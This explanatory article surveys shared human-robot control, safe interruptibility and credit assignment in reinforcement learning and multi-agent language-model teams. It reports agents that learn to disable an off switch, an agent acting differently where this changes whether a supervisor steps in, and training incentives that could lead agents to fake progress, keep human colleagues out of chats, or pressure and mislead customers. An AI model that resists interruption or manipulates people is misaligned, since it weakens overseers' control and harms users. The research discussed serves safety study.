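With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute and the others 2.1 times as many, according to the published figures in the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The preprint reports that the copilot cut the median time needed to settle on a target from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, but did not significantly shorten the time it took to reach one. Lee and colleagues note that the copilot identified the right target in every successful trial, but this is weak evidence of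 its accuracy because a trial could hardly have succeeded otherwise.

The study did not test the copilot without a person, but we can estimate how it would have done. With no brain signal, it could only have guessed among eight targets and would have been right about one time in eight.

A more striking result comes from a task in which participants used a robot arm to move a particular block to a particular cross. A second copilot, which used a camera, grasped a block whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of it and released it near a cross. Without this copilot, participants had to hold the arm still over a block to pick it up. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) reports in its supplement that the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The copilot alone would presumably have scored zero too, since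 it did not steer the arm towards anything. So this is close to a pure AND case, in which it makes no sense to ask which of the two achieved the ten successes.

In a longer task with four blocks, he got 93% of them to the right place, compared with 10 in 32 in the shorter task. But he could correct his mistakes in the longer task, whereas each trial of the shorter one ended as soon as he put a block down.

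### Each alone, and both together

In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured all three conditions. Their robot used a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They combined its commands with a person's in three ways: an equal blend, full control for the person whenever they steered, and a blend whose α depended on how closely the two sets of commands agreed. The table gives success rates, with a range where they tried more than one of these methods.

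| Test | Robot alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm, 13 volunteers | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3–77.4% |
| Simulation, 14 volunteers | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0–75.0% |
| Simulation with altered tasks, expert user | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6–97.4% |
| Simulated kitchen, expert user | 91.3% | 47.4% | 94.9% |

The last two rows show that a good joint result can hide a weak partner. The joint scores are similar, but the robot was nearly useless alone in one test and needed little help in the other. The person's 47.4% in the kitchen is partly due to a strict time limit, and it rose to 86.8% when the limit was tripled.

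The first row allows a stronger conclusion. At most 8.3% + 34.5% = 42.8% of the trials could have succeeded with the robot or the person alone. With the takeover rule, 77.4% succeeded. So if these rates are accurate, at least a third of the trials succeeded only because both took part. In the kitchen, by contrast, the minimum share of tasks in which the person made the difference is only about 4%.

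The comparison does not show how to divide the credit for those joint successes. The time each party spent in control is not a reliable measure. People steered the real arm for about 44% of the time, but a brief correction can decide the outcome. In a demonstration of another system, *Assistron* (2026), the robot acted alone for more than half the time but still needed the user to guide a pen over a cup and to back the arm away from a drawer.

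The weight α is also a poor measure of the person's contribution. Under the rule based on agreement, the robot gets 99.8% of the weight when the two commands point in the same direction and 0.2% when they are opposed. A person who steers perfectly in line with the robot would therefore seem to have contributed almost nothing.

The result depends partly on how the designers chose to blend the two partners' commands. In the simulation, the same people and the same robot succeeded 44% of the time with equal blending and 75% with the rule based on agreement, a difference of 31 percentage points. One task required people to steer against the robot for a long time, and with equal weights, opposite commands of equal strength cancel out.

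Removing one partner to measure its contribution also changes how the other behaves. A person working alone has to control every movement, and a robot working alone never continues from a position that a person has steered it into. One remedy is to replace a partner instead of removing it. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people shared a robotic hand with three versions of its control program, in an order that varied from person to person. Their average time fell from 306 seconds on the first trial to 235 on the third. Because the order varied, this improvement must have come mainly from people learning, not from a better program in the later trials.

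## What does a learning agent conclude when someone overrides its actions?

People adapt to a robot's help, and a robot that is still learning also adapts to people's corrections, though we don't always want it to. It should learn from a person taking the controls because it missed a cup, but not from being switched off for maintenance. In particular, it should not learn to keep people away from the switch. What the robot learns from an override depends on small details of the training algorithm.

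### A robot that stays indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximises its reward will stay inside and sort. The designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor job and wrote the reward correctly, but the shutdowns changed the task.

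Whether the robot learns this depends on how it estimates the value of its actions. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each step, the method moves the entry a little towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · (target − Q(s, a))

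Here η sets the size of the correction. The target is the reward r just received plus the estimated value of the next state, s′. Q-learning estimates that value from the best action available in s′, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent takes. But if someone overrides the agent, "next action" could mean either the action the agent chose or the one executed instead.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models this ambiguity as a modified-action Markov decision process (MDP), which adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without interference, it equals the policy's probability of choosing that action, π(a | s). The function can represent a human override, a rule that forbids certain actions, a damaged motor or the blending of two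 commands. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects a program before letting it act.

Sarsa now splits into two versions, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual and empirical. The targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the maximum over all actions a′
- virtual Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy
- empirical Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed in s′

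The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. We can ignore it in the warehouse example. Suppose the robot is outside and its policy is to carry a box, which earns a reward of 1, but half the time a person makes it shut down instead, which earns 0.

| Method | Next action in the target | Learned value of going outside |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one (carry) | 1 |
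| Virtual Sarsa | the chosen one (carry) | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | the executed one (carry or shut down) | 0.5 |

Since sorting is worth 0.6, the robot goes outside under Q-learning and virtual Sarsa and stays inside under empirical Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered, provided training keeps covering every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for one at the current step, so a robot already outside would still choose to carry a box. In some environments, empirical Sarsa has no stable solution.

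Orseau and Armstrong had already proved the result for Q-learning when the overrides are interruptions. They had also fixed Sarsa with the same change that turns it into virtual Sarsa. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before. Such an agent doesn't avoid or seek interruptions.

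The proof requires that interruptions sometimes fail, because a robot that people always interrupted in the same place could never find out what happens there. Orseau and Armstrong let the probability that the red button works start below 1 and approach 1 as training goes on. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a button that works every time from the first day. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once.

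### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small tests in which ignoring overrides is right in one and wrong in the other. In both, an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step.

In the off-switch test, the shortest path to the goal leads through a corridor where the agent has a 50% chance of being held in place until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer path and step on a button that disables this interruption, but the designers want it to leave the button alone. In the whisky test, the agent can pick up a flask worth 5 points on its way to the goal, but random moves then replace its chosen ones 90% of the time. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

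Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on both tests. One was an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn more reward. They shrank the whisky grid to make learning easier. Because drunkenness does less harm on a small grid, they also biased the random moves away from the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
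| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm handled both cases correctly, because each one treats a supervisor who holds the agent still and a drink that makes it stumble as the same thing, a difference between the chosen and the executed action. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore that difference, so they value the drunk agent's position as if the agent were sober. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy take it into account, so pressing the button increases their reward.

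Leike and colleagues had attributed similar results to Sarsa being "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning being "off-policy", meaning that it can evaluate a different one. But virtual Sarsa is also on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, so this distinction does not predict the outcome. A result from the earlier tests fits the newer explanation better. Rainbow, a neural-network relative of Q-learning, drank the whisky when its target used the reward from one step, but soon learned to avoid it when the target added up the rewards from three. Those three steps include random moves, so the executed actions affect the target again.

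A designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by deciding whether each change to the agent's actions counts as an override or as part of the world, which in practice means choosing which action to record. If the designer records the drunk agent's executed action, "left", a bad result counts against going left. Recording its chosen action, "right", treats the move left as part of the world, so a Q-learning agent learns that moving right no longer works after a drink, and avoids the flask. Likewise, in the off-switch test, Rainbow ignored interruptions only after Leike and colleagues had changed their code to use the executed action. If the chosen action were recorded, carrying boxes would appear to fail half the time, and the warehouse robot would stay indoors even under Q-learning.

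This solution works only when the change to the agent's action depends on what the policy does in the current state, so a supervisor who reacts to the policy as a whole cannot be modelled as part of the environment in this way. The evolution strategy can adapt even to such a supervisor. In another experiment, Langlois and Everitt found that it learned to behave differently where doing so affected whether the supervisor would step in.

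Ignoring overrides also reduces an agent's reward. An agent that leaves the off switch alone fails to reach the goal in half its episodes. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which represents the possible override as a chance event between the agent's decision and the next state, notes that ignoring how the override works is generally suboptimal. Designers who want a safely interruptible agent deliberately give up some reward.

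### Copying the person who takes over

Engineers now train real robots with a person standing by who can take over, usually with a joystick-like 3D mouse. They want the robot to learn from these overrides. The methods differ in how they treat the human's steps and the robot's steps just before the takeover.

The simplest approach is to treat the human's actions as demonstrations and train the robot to copy them. HG-DAgger, an older method that researchers still use for comparison, does this. It works well if the corrections are good, but *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that they often are not. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the researchers compared each action with the best one according to a fully trained policy. After an average corrective action, the task would take 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with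 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person moved the arm further from success. People may be worse at corrections because they have to start from wherever the robot got stuck.

A person may also be following a different plan, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot has learned to grip it from the right. If the robot then copies the person's actions, it mixes two good solutions into one that may be bad.

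The resulting bias keeps the robot close to the human's level. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to route two cables with and without a constant penalty for departing from a reference policy learned from human actions. After about 70 minutes, the robot succeeded 45% of the time with the penalty and 90% without it. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) compromise by requiring the robot to stay close to the human's actions only in states where people act consistently. For example, people hanging up a decorative knot all pick it up in much the same way but vary in the steps that need precision. This robot reached 90% success in at most half the time that HIL-SERL took.

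*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which adds human corrections to the stored experience from which the robot learns by reinforcement, rather than training the robot to copy them. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, its robots succeeded every time on nearly all tasks. They also needed less help as training went on, whereas takeovers did not necessarily decrease with HG-DAgger.

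Copying can still be the better choice when time is short. In Luo and colleagues' tests, HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, including 86.7% to 16.7% at pushing a block into position. HIL-SERL did far worse in these tests than in the original ones, which also shows how much these comparisons depend on the tasks and the training time.

### Punishing the need for help

An agent can also learn from the fact that the person took over, whatever they did next. *RLIF* (2023) derives the robot's reward from the decision to intervene, so it needs neither expert corrections nor a separate measure of success. *Res-HIL* (2026) keeps the reward for finishing the task and penalizes the last few steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the final step. It applies these penalties only for the first few takeovers in an episode, so that they do not outweigh the reward for success.

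It is hard to tell which steps deserve the penalty. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when the robot has made no progress for a while, not when it makes one bad move. The robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. A rule based on recent progress caught 61% of the moments when people were in control, though only 17.5% of its alarms were right. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%. *MILE* (2025) likewise assumes that people take over because they predict a failure, without seeing what the robot was about to do.

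Penalties also undo safe interruptibility. An override does not change the Q-learning target, because the value of the next state does not depend on it, but a penalty does, because it is part of the reward r. If the warehouse workers' shutdowns carried a penalty, the robot would learn to stay indoors even under Q-learning. A robot can also reduce its penalties by doing the job better or by giving people less reason to step in. If people step in when they see no progress, the robot might avoid penalties just by appearing to make progress.

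### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

Suppose a robot knocks a peg out of line, a person takes over, and the peg goes in 50 steps later. If success gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.98, the return recorded for the mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Without the person, the robot might have failed and received no reward. Some of that credit is justified if the robot will eventually learn to straighten the peg itself, but until then it makes the mistake look like a step towards success. A robot trained on such values may come to rely on people to correct its mistakes.

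Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much a robot trained with HIL-SERL overvalues its mistakes when a human takes over and the episode succeeds. In such episodes, they picked out the stretches where the robot had gone wrong and compared its neural network's value estimates for those steps with the rewards that followed. The estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114. The true error is probably larger, because the rewards used for comparison already include the benefit of the rescue.

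Takeovers can distort what HIL-SERL learns, even though it takes the next action in its target from the robot's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does. They would do no harm if the values were stored in a table and the agent had unlimited experience, but the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state. A person who steps in prevents the robot's own failure from playing out. The network then has to estimate how the attempt would have ended, and the nearest examples it has are probably the human's successes.

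Liu and colleagues address this problem by lowering the value of the steps that led to the takeover. A small model, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how far the task has progressed and flags the stretch where progress fell. At the takeover, the method compares the network's value for the robot's action with its value for the human's. If the robot's is higher, the ranking is wrong, and the method subtracts the difference from the targets of the flagged steps, with more weight on the later ones. It also pushes the policy towards the human's first corrective action.

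Average success across the five tasks rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On one task, Liu and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed. After 30 minutes, the robot succeeded 90% of the time with both parts, 80% without the push towards human actions and 60% without the corrected values. So correcting the credit for mistakes seems to matter more. These results are good evidence that rescues slow learning, but they do not show that any robot made mistakes in order to get help.

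A reward for being rescued could produce exactly that. Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method gives the robot a bonus for every step under human control, to encourage it to explore the places where people took it. With a single value network, the bonus would flow back to the steps before the takeover and reward the mistakes that caused it. In a small navigation test this happened, and the agent got stuck. They therefore train two networks:

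- task network: target = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- bonus network: target = r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

In both targets, a′ comes from the robot's own policy. The policy learns from the bonus network, but both targets take the value of the next state from the task network, so the bonus does not change the values of earlier steps. On a task in which the robot used two arms to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, this method succeeded in 50% of attempts. Without the bonus, it never succeeded and needed 36 takeovers during training instead of 17.

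Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the episodes in which someone intervened is likely to introduce a bias too. For example, a robot's way of gripping a glass might work half the time, while in the other half a person grabs the arm before the glass falls. If we delete every attempt with a takeover, the grip appears to work every time. Deleting only the human's steps is no better, since the failed attempts then have no ending. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their method with six others, none of which discards the takeovers.

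### From small tables to language models

None of these experiments trained a language-model agent, such as one that handles support calls or writes code. Developers often train such agents by policy gradients, which do without a table of values. The agent acts, and training then makes each action more or less likely according to the reward G that followed:

change in the policy's parameters ∝ G · ∇ log π(a | s)

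The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa do not cover a support agent, because they assume a limited number of states that the agent visits again and again, and a support agent rarely has the same conversation twice. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly are easy to make safely interruptible.

The closest evidence is from Leike and colleagues, who also tested a policy-gradient method called A2C and found that it learned to disable the off switch. We would expect this from the formula. The formula contains no next action, so designers cannot make the agent ignore overrides by using the chosen action instead of the executed one. G is the reward that followed, including the effects of every interruption and rescue.

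The problem of rescue could therefore be worse for language-model agents than for robots. Suppose a support agent gives a customer wrong instructions, then a human colleague takes over the chat and helps the customer fix their phone. If training gives the whole conversation a reward of 1, it makes the wrong instructions more likely. Leaving the colleague's messages out of the update stops the agent from imitating them, but still rewards the agent's earlier messages. If training instead scores every takeover as a failure, the agent has a reason to keep colleagues out of the chat.

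Leike and colleagues mention another proposal: continuing the interrupted episode in a simulation, so that the agent receives the reward it would have earned without the interruption. This is easier for software agents than for robots, because engineers can copy a database or a folder of code and let the agent continue in the copy. For a support call, they would also have to simulate the customer, and the reward would be only as accurate as that simulation.

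## How can a shared reward be divided among those who earned it?

A policy-gradient method scales each update by the reward that followed, regardless of whose actions produced it. In the AND call, data returns only if the agent enables roaming and the customer turns off airplane mode. If the customer turns it off 60% of the time, an agent that always enables roaming still earns nothing in 40% of calls. In the OR call, either a reset by the agent or a reboot by the customer is enough, so an agent that does nothing earns the full reward whenever the customer reboots.

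Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose an agent enables roaming in ten AND calls, of which six succeed. The average reward is 0.6, so GRPO makes the agent's words more likely in the successful calls, with a weight of 0.4, and less likely in the failed ones, with a weight of −0.6. The agent acted correctly in all ten, so these adjustments all reflect what the customers did. GRPO also does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within a call. According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), every token (a word or part of one) in an attempt gets the same credit.

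Over many calls, these errors average out. In the AND case, enabling roaming earns 0.6 on average and doing nothing earns 0. In the OR case, resetting the line earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0.6. The right action earns more in both cases, but the agent needs many calls to find this out, and more as the team grows. If ten workers each finish their own job half the time and the reward is the number of finished jobs, any one worker's job accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the reward.

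### Subtracting what the others achieved

A *difference reward* compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one actor had done something else:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a with aᵢ replaced by cᵢ)

Here a is everyone's actions, and cᵢ is a default action for actor i, such as doing nothing. For one of the ten workers, the second term is the number of jobs the other nine finished, so subtracting it leaves only the worker's own job.

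If the default action is to do nothing, the difference reward is the but-for test expressed as a number. When both parties take their step, each gets 1 − 0 = 1 in the AND case, so the credits for one success add up to 2. In the OR case, each gets 1 − 1 = 0, so neither gets credit even though the phone now works.

These totals do no harm in training, absurd as they look, because it matters only that better actions earn more. In the OR case, a reset earns 0 when the customer reboots and 1 in the 40% of calls when they don't, or 0.4 on average. Doing nothing always earns 0. The gap of 0.4 is the same as under the shared reward, but the passive agent no longer gets credit for the customer's work. An agent that enables roaming for a customer who never touches the phone still gets 0 under the difference reward, because its step was useless in that call.

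Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, used an early form of this reward to train routers, which choose paths for data through a network. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees the world as if he had never been born. In one example, two routers can each send a packet over a shared link, which costs x³ in total for x packets, or over their own private link, which costs 2. A router that ignores the other picks the shared link, because one packet there costs only 1. If both pick it, the total cost is 8, compared with 4 if both use their private links. Under a difference reward, a router that joins the other on the shared link is penalized for the whole increase, 8 − 1 = 7, so its private link is the better choice. In simulations, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher with ordinary shortest-path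 routing than with routers trained in this way.

Wolpert and Tumer also prove that an actor cannot raise its own reward while lowering the team's. The subtracted term does not depend on the actor's choice, so any change in that choice that raises the actor's reward raises the team's by the same amount.

This holds for any default action, but the credit depends on which default the designer picks. If the default in the AND case is to enable roaming, an agent that enables it for a cooperative customer gets 0, and one that does nothing gets −1. The agent would learn the same behavior as before, but anyone who reads the credit as the agent's share of the success would reach a different conclusion. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's past actions, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

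Another way to avoid the choice is to average over everything the agent might have done. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, do this in a method called COMA. They train a *critic*, a neural network that sees the whole state and everyone's actions and estimates the total future reward Q. The credit for agent i is then

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) · Q(s, a with aᵢ replaced by b)

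where hᵢ is what the agent has seen and done so far. The second term is a *counterfactual baseline*: the reward to expect if the agent had chosen afresh from its own policy while the others did what they did. Only training needs the critic. The finished agents act on what each of them can see. COMA also needs no extra simulations, whereas a plain difference reward requires either a known reward function or a simulator that can rerun each step once for every agent. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft, COMA did better than similar methods without the baseline, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that saw the full state.

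COMA's weak point is its critic, which has to learn the value of every combination of actions while the agents' behaviour keeps changing. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) instead learn to predict only the immediate reward, which is easier, and subtract that. Their method did better than COMA, particularly with more agents, though it has a drawback when agents influence each other.

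### Shares that add up

Difference rewards cannot divide a bonus, because they may hand out twice the bonus or none of it. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, always divides exactly what there is. It imagines the actors joining the team one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

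The sum runs over all groups S that do not include actor i, n is the number of actors, and v(S) is the result when only the members of S take part.

Two actors can join in only two orders. In the AND case, the agent adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. In the OR case, it adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. Its average is one half in both cases, and so is the customer's.

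| Rule | AND case: agent + customer | OR case: agent + customer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Difference reward | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using the Shapley value to divide a reward among a team of language models. They call it fair because actors who contribute equally get equal shares, actors who contribute nothing get nothing, and the shares add up to the result. Researchers also use it to divide blame. But a share of one half does not show whether the phone would have worked without the agent.

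A fair division can also be a poor incentive. Suppose that in the OR case the customer is going to reboot anyway, and that a reset interrupts other customers' calls, which subtracts 0.2 from the total result. The reset then lowers the total from 1 to 0.8. The agent's difference reward for resetting is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so it learns not to reset the line. Its Shapley value for resetting is the average of 0.8 (joining first) and −0.2 (joining second), which is 0.3. Since doing nothing earns 0, an agent rewarded this way learns to reset the line even though this only does harm. Yang and colleagues write that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no Shapley credit, but in the OR case without the interrupted calls, it earns half.

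The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a result for every possible group of agents, and ten agents can form 1,024 groups. It also requires deciding what the team would have done without its absent members. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the record up to a missing agent's first turn, then having the remaining agents rewrite their messages while the missing one stays silent or is replaced by a fixed model. Their proposal is theoretical, with no experiments.

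### Does influence count?

If the remaining agents write new messages, they may act differently than before. In the phone calculations, by contrast, the customer did the same thing whatever the agent did, so the calculations leave out any influence the agent has on the customer.

Suppose that roaming is already on and data will return if the customer turns off airplane mode. Suppose also that 30% of customers do so after a vague message and 90% do so after clear instructions. The *total effect* of clear instructions, compared with vague ones, on the probability that data returns is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. But if we hold the customer's action fixed, the effect is 0, because whether data returns then depends only on whether the customer turned off airplane mode.

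Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects, and the designer has to choose between them. If the agent gets credit only with the customer's action held fixed, it will never learn to explain anything. Giving it credit for its total effect will teach it whatever makes customers comply, which may include pressure and false claims. The designer cannot tell a good explanation from a convincing lie by compliance rates alone, and so has to penalise lies in some other way.

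Wolpert and Tumer faced this choice with their routers. In their theory, an actor's "effect set" contains everything its action influences, and the difference reward sets all of it to zero. In the phone example, this would cancel the customer's action too, so clear instructions would earn 0.9 on average and vague ones 0.3. The gap is still 0.6, but the agent also gets credit for the 30% of customers who would have found the switch anyway. In their experiments, they left out any influence that ran through what other routers observed or learned. They had argued that such minor influences add more noise than information, which may be true of routers but not of a support agent.

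Formulas that hold the partner's action fixed can also differ in how long they do so. COMA holds it fixed only for the current step. Its estimate Q accounts for everyone's later actions, so an instruction gets credit if the customer acts on it at the next step, provided the critic has learned that the instruction has this effect.

Castellini and colleagues compute a separate difference at each step and add them up. If the customer flips the switch while the agent is waiting, nothing the agent could have done at that moment would have changed the reward, so the difference is 0 and the instruction from the step before gets no credit. More generally, their method subtracts the average over the agent's own choices at each step, so the later differences average zero whatever the agent did earlier. Their proof that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged treats later states as if they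 did not depend on the agent's earlier actions, which is valid when an action affects only the immediate reward but not when advice leads to a reward at a later step.

### Teams of language models

Language models that work in teams influence each other almost entirely through text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of models that solve mathematics problems together. The agents take turns, with one planning and monitoring and the other doing the detailed reasoning. In ReMA, an existing method, both get the same reward for a correct final answer.

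After training, the reasoning agent often repeated or summarised the planner's message, or left its turn blank. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent *lazy*. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one step and checked how much its predictions for the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On a standard set of 500 problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after.

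Zhang and colleagues blame the training formula, which divides each update by the number of turns. Each turn gets half the credit in a successful two-turn conversation, but only a sixth in a six-turn one. This favours short conversations, and those with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training. The explanation is incomplete because the same division makes each turn of a short failed conversation lose more than each turn of a long one, whereas Zhang and colleagues state that it loses less.

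Their solution removes the division and gives each step extra credit for its influence on the next one. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it for doing so when this helps. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained with GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
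| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, shared reward | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, with all three changes | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Two agents sharing a reward did worse than one agent. On a set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% with the division restored and 45.3% without the credit for influence. A misleading step can influence the next one as much as a helpful step can, so the reward for a correct answer has to make up for this weakness in the credit for influence.

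*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner divides up a question and workers search for information. Each agent's reward combines the correctness of the final answer, the validity of its tool calls and a credit for its own contribution. The paper describes the credit as Shapley-based, but it calculates a worker's credit as a single difference, the team's result minus the result with that worker's part masked and the other agents' steps preserved. So two workers who find the same fact may both get a credit of 0, as in the OR case. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as 0.

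SHARP averaged 32.6 over four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 for the best earlier team, which had a shared reward, and 27.9 for a single trained agent. On one of these sets, the score was 47.0 with no individual credit, 47.6 with credit for the planner only, 48.0 with credit for the workers only and 50.8 with both. The share of workers whose removal would have improved the answer fell from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the share whose removal would have made it worse rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. Removing any one of the remaining workers, more than 80% of the total, would have made no difference. The paper suggests that much of their work could be redundant or neutral. But removing one worker can also make no difference because another backed it up, in which case removing both would do harm.

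SHARP keeps the other agents' steps as they were, so a worker gets no credit for prompting a colleague to search in a better place. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, count this kind of influence. In each pair, a Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. They calculate the Thinker's credit by having the Solver answer the same problem again without the Thinker's text, then subtracting that score from the pair's. This has to be a total effect because everything the Thinker achieves goes through the Solver. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead combines the pair's score with the score it gets alone.

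The gains over a shared reward were small and uneven. With GRPO, all four models improved by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points (5 to 11 problems) on the same standard set of 500 problems. On a smaller set of competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on the 500 problems. The new method also used more computation than the shared reward because the Solver has to answer again, so ordinary training with the same amount of computation might have produced some of the gains.

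Differences of one or two points are hard to interpret without repeated training runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit in language-model training. Zhang examined 27 papers on agents closely and found that only nine reported repeated runs. Only four of the 69 present methods mainly for dividing credit among several agents. Zhang argues that "credit" has no definite meaning until researchers specify what the action is compared with and how everyone behaves afterwards. The survey also lists credit for useful messages as an open problem. Li and colleagues' method at least partly addresses this problem, since the Thinker's only output is a message.

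### When the partner is a person

Li and colleagues can run the Solver again without the Thinker's text because the Solver is a program. A customer who has heard clear instructions cannot forget them and show what they would have done after vague ones. COMA can average over each agent's policy, but a customer has no such policy to average over, and no critic has access to everything the customer knows.

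A company can still measure the average total effect by choosing at random which customers get which instructions. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other fix their phones, the effect is about 0.6, even though nobody knows what any individual would have done with the other instructions. This works well for large effects, but to detect a change from 90% to 92% reliably, the company would need more than 3,000 calls with each version.

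People also change in the meantime, and engineers can't hold them fixed while training an agent, as they can with a software partner. If customers remember earlier calls, the share who find the switch after a vague message might rise from 30% to 60%. The effect of clear instructions would then fall from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

Simulated customers can be rerun with their behavior held fixed, but the agent then learns what influences the simulator, not necessarily what influences real customers. In τ²-Bench, simulated customers use their phones only when asked, so instructions that work 90% of the time would get the full 0.9 in credit, even though some real customers would have needed no help.

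The remaining option is to use records of past calls, but what customers privately know can distort the result. For example, a voice agent might give detailed instructions mostly to customers who don't sound confident. The log would contain only which instructions it gave and whether the phone worked.

| Customers | Detailed instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 confident | 9 of 10 succeed | 72 of 90 succeed |
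| 100 unsure | 45 of 90 succeed | 2 of 10 succeed |
| All, as in the log | 54 of 100 succeed | 74 of 100 succeed |

Detailed instructions raise success by 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, and would raise it by 20 on average. In the log, however, success is 20 points lower among customers who received them than among those who did not. An agent trained on that comparison would learn to explain less. If the log recorded everything the agent had based its choice on, engineers could compare similar customers and remove the bias. Without that information, collecting more data does not remove it. Zhang proves that when a record omits something that affected both the action and the result, it may be impossible to determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative.

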